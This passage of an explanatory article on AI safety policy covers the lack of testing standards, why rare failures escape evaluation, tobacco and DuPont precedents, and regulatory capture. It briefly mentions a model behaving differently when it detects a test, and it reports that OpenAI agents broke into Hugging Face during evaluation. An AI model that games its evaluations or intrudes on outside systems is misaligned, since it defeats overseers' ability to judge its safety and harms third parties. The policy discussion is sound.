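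Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told Associated Press that AI has no universal standards for testing whether systems are safe and secure, unlike aviation or financial services. Ball says researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and thinks they may never solve these problems perfectly. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

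Tests are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day. More tests would solve this problem, unless the test tasks differ from real ones or the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests, but a model may learn to do this without anyone intending it.

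An AI evaluation can also harm third parties, unlike a car crash test. While OpenAI was evaluating its agents, they broke into Hugging Face.

Some useful duties don't require proof that a model is safe. Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, telling the public about a model's risks and giving the government access before release. Developers already know how to do much of this, and it resembles what SB 53 and the European rules require. Tobacco is the closest precedent, because Congress regulated labels, marketing and new products without waiting for a safe cigarette. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, cites that history in warning that disclosure alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.

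Without a fix, developers also have less reason to stop opposing a law once it is in force. They have to pay for new evaluations of every model, and perhaps delay its release, so repeal would still save them money after years of compliance. No developer can yet hope to profit as DuPont did, by selling the safe replacement that the law requires its customers to buy.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares calls for more evidence before regulating AI with the "Deny and Delay Playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. But a company that says nobody knows how to certify a model is currently right, so honest objections are hard to tell apart from self-interested ones. It is fair to ask such a company which test result would change its mind, and whether it will give outsiders the access they need to run the test.

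Some campaigners conclude that stopping development is the only reliable protection. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development. Developers would probably fight such a law much harder than an audit requirement. DuPont could give up CFCs because it had another gas to sell, but a company whose purpose is to build superintelligence has no substitute for it.

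The missing test leaves open who will decide what counts as safe enough. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, told Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight by the centre. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups called for the government to set binding standards instead. The signatories included Common Sense Media, which had joined OpenAI in a ballot campaign that January. Officials would still need people who understand the models, and many of those people work for the developers. Dickinson expects capture to be most likely in these conditions, where technology changes quickly and the industry knows much more than its regulators.
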